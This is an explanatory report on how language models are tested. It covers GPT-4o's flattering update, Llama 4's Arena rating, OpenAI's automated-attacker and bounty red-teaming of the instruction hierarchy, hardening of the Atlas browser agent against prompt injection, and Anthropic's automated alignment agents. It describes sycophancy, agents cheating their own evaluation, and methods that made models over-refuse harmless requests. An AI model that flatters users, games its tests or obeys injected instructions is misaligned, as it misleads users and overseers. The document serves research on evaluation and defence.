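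An attack success rate on a published dataset, unlike Meta's rate of harmful answers per hour, is based on a fixed set of attacks written against older models. Developers can train on these attacks, deliberately or by accident, so a low success rate may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those prompts. Such training helps less on Meta's measure because people can change tactics when an old attack fails, but the measure requires new human work for every version. Partly for this reason, many researchers now have language models write the attacks, which a later section covers.

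Attitudes within the field may also affect which attacks exist. One participant with a background in machine learning felt that work on rewriting prompts contributed little technically. Another complained that many attack methods expose only narrow faults, and wanted methods that could find and repair weaknesses on a large scale.

Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts. In Meta's human evaluation, longer conversations were more likely than single prompts to produce unsafe answers across the models tested. Falcon did particularly well on single prompts but much worse in conversations, so testing it only with single prompts would have made it look much safer than it was.

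## Two releases of April 2025 in which test results misled

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each presented a chat model that had done well when people compared its answers with another model's. OpenAI withdrew its model within days because the model flattered users. Meta had earned its high ranking with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download.

### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

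OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained of the model's absurd praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". The model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

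Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began moving users back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

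Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Red teaming would probably have missed the flattery too, because red teamers try to get forbidden output from a model, and flattery appears in answers to innocent questions, such as one about a cafe.

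### How approval can rise while answers get worse

Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on the cereal cafe, and the model writes two answers. One explains why the cafe will probably fail, and the other praises her vision. The training procedure scores both answers from 0 to 1 for quality and for user approval. The candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while the flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is

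reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

| Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Now suppose the developers make two changes, each of which shifts 20% of the weight to approval. The candid answer still scores higher when they test each change separately, but the flattering answer scores higher when they combine the changes, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

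The developers then run an A/B test. On questions like this one, the flattering answers raise average approval from 0.4 to 0.9, while quality falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The new version looks better because the test measures approval. The test can't reveal the fault in the reward signal because both rely on the same user reactions. Users also rate the advice within seconds, before any of them has opened a cafe.

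These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. It called its explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### The testers who objected

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt this one was slightly off. The results from tests and users were good, and OpenAI released the model despite the staff's impressions. It later said this was "the wrong call".

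Hill and Valentino-DeVries, part of a New York Times team that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers had made many candidate versions and put the best few through A/B testing. Users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

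The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a warning about the specific fault and lacked only a measurement of it.

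This episode alone can't show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than user trials, because OpenAI has not reported how often its testers dislike an update that turns out well. But these testers objected to something that no score measured, so good results in mathematics were no evidence against them. Users' approval was weak evidence against them, since people tend to approve of flattery.

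OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add flattery tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try models early. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG, the March version OpenAI had returned to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to return to an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and programming. GPT-4o stayed in use in some form until OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI officially cited declining use, but the Wall Street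 Journal reported that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

### Measuring flattery afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a flattery test. OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of realistic messages that might draw out flattery and scored the answers, with lower scores meaning less flattery.

| Model | Flattery score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
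| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, flattery was less common in the fast version than in GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a flattery score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. The card doesn't state whether a different grader marked the tests. If the same one did, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 having learned to flatter in ways that grader misses, a problem Bai and colleagues found when they scored answers with a second reward model. The trials with real users help rule out that GPT-5 had merely learned the test messages, but they don't rule out that the grading in training and in testing missed the same flattery.

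Outside researchers have since found improvements on related faults. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 behaved much more safely than GPT-4o, and research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI did not grade either study, so they are better evidence of a real change than its own scores, though neither measured everyday flattery alone.

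### How votes become a rating

An A/B test compares versions of one company's model, while visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between anonymous models from many companies. The Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed test because visitors keep writing new prompts.

The site can't simply rank models by their share of wins, since some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

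P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss Meta used for Llama 2's reward models is built on the same formula. Suppose model A beats B in 75% of their contests and B beats C in two thirds of theirs. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results and imply that A would beat C 6 times out of 7, even if the two never meet. When thousands of votes don't fit together perfectly, the software calculates the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. It then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

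The formula assumes that the contest stays the same, but the prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, which left many of the old ratings based on old prompts. When they simulated four models and retired one before the mix of tasks changed, the four ranked in a different order.

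### The Llama 4 that people voted for

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that rating put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

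On 8 April the Arena's operators released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The operators added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. In a statement that Willison quotes, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

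Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and a vice-president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid custom versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Even so, the rating was for a different version from the one Meta released. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on a separate index that combines many benchmarks. The released model was reasonably capable, but the experimental version's Arena rating was not a good reason to place it second.

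### Picking one variant out of 27

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to this release, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main site, and no academic laboratory had any. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors work at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena.

The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they used a simulation to estimate the rating gain from publishing only the best of several variants. The simulated variants had an average rating of 1200. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ.

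They also ran a small experiment with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the paper's error margins are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is only about one standard error, which chance would often produce. The 38-point gap is just over two standard errors.

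Picking the best variant can raise a developer's score in two ways. The variant may have been lucky, as with the identical copies, in which case the gain disappears when new people vote. Or it may really win more votes, perhaps because it is more accurate or just chattier, and that advantage will persist in new votes whatever its cause. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the experimental Maverick's score of 1417 came from either kind of selection and how much from tuning one version to please voters.

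Testing more variants also gives a company more of the Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of them with one variant and 19.4% with three. The prompts are useful for preparing a model because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on equal amounts of data, with a different share from the Arena in each. They measured how often each version beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts.

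| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while scores on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The fall is too small and irregular to show that Arena data does harm, but the gain in wins didn't extend to exam questions.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, disputed much of this. They had published their policy on private testing in March 2024 and said any company could test models this way. They calculated that choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points to a score, and that new votes soon remove that gain. They also noted that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, and that a language model, not people, had judged the ArenaHard contests.

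The 11 points are a fair estimate of the gain from luck. They don't include the gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer, which the operators consider a benefit. In an earlier statement that The Decoder quotes, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions. That is a good argument if the company releases the variant it tested, and if what wins votes also serves people well. But Meta released a different version from the experimental one it tested, and GPT-4o's update had just shown that a model can win votes without serving people well.

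Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, allows only models that are or soon will be publicly available onto the leaderboard. A company that lists a model before its official release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

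These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta had released it, and they also account for luck in the scores. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit each company to perhaps three variants and to publish every score. Arena still allows multiple private variants and shares their results only with the company, so a developer can still choose the version voters like best.

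### What separate probes could have caught

OpenAI had no test for the quality that went wrong. Meta ran its test on a version tuned to win, then advertised the result alongside a different version. A separate set of human-written probes, prompts designed to reveal one fault, could have helped both companies in different ways.

A writer can test for flattery by asking the same question twice, each time stating an opposite opinion. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a journalist who told ChatGPT in 2026 that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It answered, "I agree with part of that". In a new conversation she said that social media had made people lonelier, and it answered, "Broadly, yes". One pair proves little, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next and the second opinion may be better supported. But if OpenAI had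 given 200 such probes to both GG and HH, and GG had flattered the user in 20% of them and HH in 30%, the difference would have been a little over two standard errors, and the testers would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

To write probes for flattery, somebody would first have had to think of it. This was possible, since OpenAI had discussed the risk and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The writers would also have had to choose the right subjects. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic later found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Probes about business plans could have missed most of this flattery. Short probes would also have missed flattery that builds up over weeks. GG already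 flattered people too much, so comparing HH with GG alone would have made HH look only somewhat worse.

Since then, OpenAI has also tested models before release on conversations like those in real use. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it uses the results to estimate how often a model will misbehave. The conversations can include situations that no writer would have invented, but someone still has to decide which faults the graders look for.

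Probes with agreed answers could have shown whether the experimental version of Llama 4 was more accurate than the downloadable one or just more entertaining. They could not have shown which version people would enjoy more, which the Arena's voters were well placed to judge. The probes would have become another development set if Meta had used them to choose among its 27 variants, so someone outside the company would have had to keep them private and run them on the version Meta released.

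## Loops in which models write the attacks or do the research, 2025 and 2026

Language models can write probes and attacks much faster and more cheaply than people. By 2026, OpenAI had used one model to attack another throughout its training, and Anthropic had AI agents running entire rounds of the loop.

### Imitating the people who attack

Training on machine-written attacks doesn't always help against human ones. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this with Adversarial NLI, training BERT on the round 1 attacks and evaluating it on rounds 2 and 3. To get more training data without paying more writers, they fine-tuned T5 to produce statements like those in round 1. T5 was about as good at the task as BERT, so any gain would have to come from the imitated attacks rather than from a better model's knowledge.

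One method, direct imitation, gives T5 a passage and a label and has it write a statement to match. The other, guided imitation, adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. The guided version mostly recombines phrases. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016".

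For comparison, they used TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two programs that swap individual words. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round 1 attacks | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Plus TextFooler's word swaps | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Plus BERT-Attack's word swaps | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Plus direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
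| Plus guided imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on the human attacks from round 1 had left BERT no better than chance, about 33%, on the later rounds. Training on guided imitations of those attacks raised its accuracy to 43.4% on round 2. Nie and colleagues had reached 45.2% by adding examples from round 2. The word swaps lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and barely changed it on the third. Guided imitations of ordinary SNLI and MNLI statements left BERT near chance on both later rounds, so the benefit depended on imitating statements that people had written to fool a model.

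Neither correct labels nor success at fooling BERT, the usual signs of a good attack, predicted which data would help. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method, 78% of the guided imitations had the correct label, compared with 51% of TextFooler's examples and 39% of the direct imitations. Yet the direct imitations helped and TextFooler's examples did not, even though TextFooler's correctly labelled attacks fooled BERT at least 94% of the time. The researchers could not explain these results.

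The method needs some human attacks to imitate. With 1,024 of them, direct imitation raised accuracy on both later rounds by 4 to 7 points, but with 200 or fewer it lowered accuracy on round 2. Gains on later rounds of the hate-speech data from Vidgen and colleagues were only about the size of the standard error. BERT's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell, and nobody asked people to attack the improved model.

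### A task that a program can grade

OpenAI's later project, on what a chat model should do when its instructions conflict, did include new human attacks on the improved model. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, in an order called the instruction hierarchy. The system message, which holds the model provider's own rules, comes first, followed by instructions from the application's developer, then the user, then text from tools, such as a web page.

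In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers. A student asks for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should help with the first step and leave the student to finish.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the answers that the source with priority *i* allows. Going from the highest priority to the lowest,

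*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any answer remains, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message requires an answer in JSON, a data format, and the user asks for three French cities, the model can satisfy both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the two instructions conflict, and the model ignores the request for prose.

Redwood had no program that could recognise a real failure. OpenAI avoided this problem by choosing tasks that a short Python program can grade. The model might have to include the word "kiwi" in its answer, or never reveal a PIN. The attacker controls only the lower-priority message, so the program can check the same condition whatever the attacker writes, and nobody has to verify a label.

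A language model drafted the tasks and their graders. The researchers then tested each grader on answers that should pass and answers that should fail, and reviewed the tasks by hand. They kept the tasks simple because an attacker could make the model fail a counting task just by giving it thousands of words to count, which has nothing to do with conflicting instructions.

### The attacker's loop

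The model in training was GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker was another language model without safety training. Each training example took four steps:

1. The attacker reads the higher-priority instruction and writes a message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break it.
2. A testing tool sends the message to the current version of GPT-5-Mini, grades the answer and returns the result.
3. The attacker revises the message and tests it again, up to a fixed number of times.
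4. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass more likely.

The attacker's parameters never change, but its messages become harder because it tests them against a model that keeps improving. This is dynamic collection with an update after every batch of attacks, rather than once a day as in the study by Wallace and colleagues.

A model could score well on such tasks by refusing any request that mentions a password. OpenAI therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the system message includes a password labeled as not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers trained a version without these tasks, it followed the higher-priority instruction slightly more often, in 95.7% of tests rather than 94.1%. But its average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and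 its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Results on fixed tests

OpenAI named the retrained model GPT-5-Mini-R. The table shows some of its results on tests that used the same prompts for both models. For the first five tests, the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, attacks from players of an online game | 0.86 | 0.94 |
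| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Earlier human red teaming, system against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Earlier human red teaming, system against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Chat answers that beat those of o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

People wrote the attacks in the first four tests, and the model improved on three of those tests. It had trained on machine-written attacks, so some of what it learned carried over to human-written ones. It also improved on conversations that no Python program could grade. With a written safety policy in its system message, it behaved unsafely in 0.7% of safety tests, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini.

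The last two rows show that the model won fewer comparisons with o1 on questions like those ChatGPT users ask, and that its style matched user preferences less well. OpenAI lists both figures under the heading "No capability regressions". That is fair for the science and maths tests, where scores hardly changed, but not for ordinary chat, where Guo and colleagues acknowledge "slight regressions".

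OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether machine-written attacks train a model better than human-written ones, because the paper reports no second model trained on human attacks equal in number or cost.

### 127 people with a bounty

OpenAI then paid 127 people across the United States to attack the models live. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Each person received ten assignments, each pairing one of three systems with one of 19 kinds of task. The systems were GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Mini-R, and GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor. The monitor is a copy of the same model that checks each answer and blocks any that break the hierarchy.

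People could keep revising their attacks, and they competed for bounties on top of their base pay. Each person assigned to a given system and task added $30 to the bounty for that pair, which was usually $510. Everyone who succeeded shared the bounty, so people had a reason to work hardest on tasks that few others could beat and to keep their methods to themselves.

| | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R | GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor |
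|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Assignments in which the attack succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Average attempts per assignment | 32.8 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Attempts for each success | about 90 | about 450 | about 610 |

The success rate fell by two thirds after the retraining, even though people made more attempts. The last row divides all attempts by the number of successes, and by that measure the model became about five times as hard to beat. (The paper's own success rates per attempt, 1.5% and 0.4%, imply a factor of about four, perhaps because Guo and colleagues averaged them in a different way.)

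The monitor's contribution is less certain. The difference between 11.7% and 7.1% is only about 1.8 standard errors, and people made fewer attempts against the monitored system.

### Why a model can pass the fixed test and fail the live one

The 19 kinds of task in the live test also appeared in the training data. They match the simplest group of tasks in that data, on which the model's training score had almost reached its maximum. People still beat the model in about one assignment in nine.

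Much of the difference probably comes from the number of attempts. An item in a fixed test usually gives an attack one chance. If a model resists 99.76% of attempts, it will look almost perfect on such a test. But if someone makes 52 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9976⁵² ≈ 11.7%,

which is the rate that OpenAI measured. With 1,000 attempts the chance would be about 91%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each failure, and that makes a persistent attacker more dangerous than this calculation suggests.

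A fixed test also can't measure further improvement once a model gets everything right. GPT-5-Mini-R scored 1.00 on the prompt-injection test, so that test can't show how much harder next year's model would be to attack. A fixed test is still useful for catching regressions, because developers can rerun it on every version at little cost. The live test would be expensive to repeat that often. The bounties alone would have come to about $29,000 if people had beaten every combination of system and task.

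The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same safeguard. On the fixed tests, adding safeguards such as the output monitor to GPT-5-Mini-R increased its resistance only slightly, and in some cases lowered it, while making the model less capable. People who could adapt their attacks succeeded least often against the monitored system. OpenAI also trained a GPT-5 attacker by reinforcement learning while keeping GPT-5-Mini-R unchanged. The attacker's success rate began low and rose steadily, but more slowly against the monitored system.

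That experiment also raises a concern about GPT-5-Mini-R, because all of its training attacks came from an attacker that did not learn. Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker and the defender together, but did not try it.

### Retraining the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI had already put a similar loop into a product. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to take control of the agent by planting instructions in a page or email that it reads. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, OpenAI announced that it had released a newly retrained agent to all Atlas users.

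OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker in this loop. The attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still work, and uses the records to improve its other safeguards. It can also add attacks that it sees criminals using.

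The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in reports from outsiders. This is good evidence that human testers alone would have missed some strategies. But OpenAI gives no success rates for human testers or the automated attacker, either before or after retraining, so nobody outside the company can tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

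GPT-5-Mini-R's score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on the later prompt-injection test, which consists of attacks like one that OpenAI had demonstrated on an older version of Atlas. This result shows that training can stop known attacks of this kind, though GPT-5-Mini-R is a different model from the Atlas agent.

### Agents that run the whole loop

In OpenAI's loop, a model wrote the attacks but people designed the training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave that job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents chose a training method, built the data, trained a small model, read the scores and tried again.

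Each team of five agents worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. The agents started from a survey of published methods and shared their results with each other. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not train the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, and a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code before it ran.

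The table lists the ten faults and how the hidden test for each one differed from the tests that guided the agents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Repeated pressure over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | An unseen type of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
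| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps for needless advantage | Unseen text games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Cases under European data law |
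| Reward hacking | Meets a measure of the goal instead of the goal | Text adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

The agents knew the names of three to five public tests for their fault, and their scores on each, but could not see the test items. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

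share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that neglects one test. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it leaves any gap fully open, the geometric mean is zero.

They never saw the hidden test or learned its name. The researchers used the test to choose among the leading methods, which made it a development set for that decision. They kept Petri, an auditing tool, for the final test. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation.

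### How well the agents' methods worked

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the tests that guided the agents. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better on almost every fault, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Judging a method required several tests. When Chen and colleagues let a team see its score on only one prompt-injection test, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Teams working on a single jailbreak test had the same problem. On two of the three tests, methods that made the model refuse harmless requests too often closed more of the gap than acceptable methods did. In one case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless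 requests.

A higher ranking also stopped predicting better audit results. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, a deception method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The agents may have begun to fit the tests, or the small models may have reached the limit of what they could learn. The researchers compared only four methods for each of two faults, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

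*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows that scores on a test of following instructions fell with the fixes for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for drops in all ten. Anthropic's announcement of the same work states that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the capability check rejected a method only if a drop was larger than about 11 to 13 points.

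A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which can score higher by luck. In others, agents built training data in the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some violations.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

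Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas through Surge AI from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. The scoring rule added to the people's disadvantage, because a human idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one test or hurt the model's capabilities too much, and its author had no chance to find out and correct it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero.

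The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on the comparison. In Anthropic's chart, the agents close 85% of the gap, averaged over the best methods from several runs, while people close 20%, averaged over the human proposals. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human proposal, it puts the agents' lead at 20%. Both methods centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

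A direct comparison would let people run experiments too, and would judge both sides on tests that neither had used. The agents would still be much cheaper. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. For the $1,200 that a researcher earned by working on one idea for eight hours, Anthropic could run a team of five agents for 60 hours.

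Chen and colleagues also gave 30 teams a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need human ideas when they work on faults that already have good tests and a large research literature.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, the trained model reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The Petri score guided the search here, so it was no longer an independent final test.

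### What people's tests still add

Automated attacks now cost less than human ones, and in Atlas they revealed strategies that people had missed. After GPT-5-Mini-R had trained against an automated attacker, people still beat it in one assignment in nine. Each kind of attacker therefore misses some of what the other finds. If the same model family writes the attacks, trains on them and grades the results, its blind spots may affect all three steps, so a developer has good reason to use people for the final test even if machines supply all the training data. A final test needs far fewer human attacks than training does.

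People also decide what counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each test before they let the agents use it, to check that the labels were right and that the test measured the intended fault. Much of the material in those tests, including the TensorTrust attacks, came from people. The agents were good at raising scores on existing tests, but they had nothing to work on where nobody had written a test. Chen and colleagues name new and rare faults as a weakness of the method. OpenAI's release tests had a similar gap before April 2025, because they did not include a test for flattery.

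Some research questions have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither agents nor people notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model. Adding human testers would not solve this, because they would have no agreed answers to test against.
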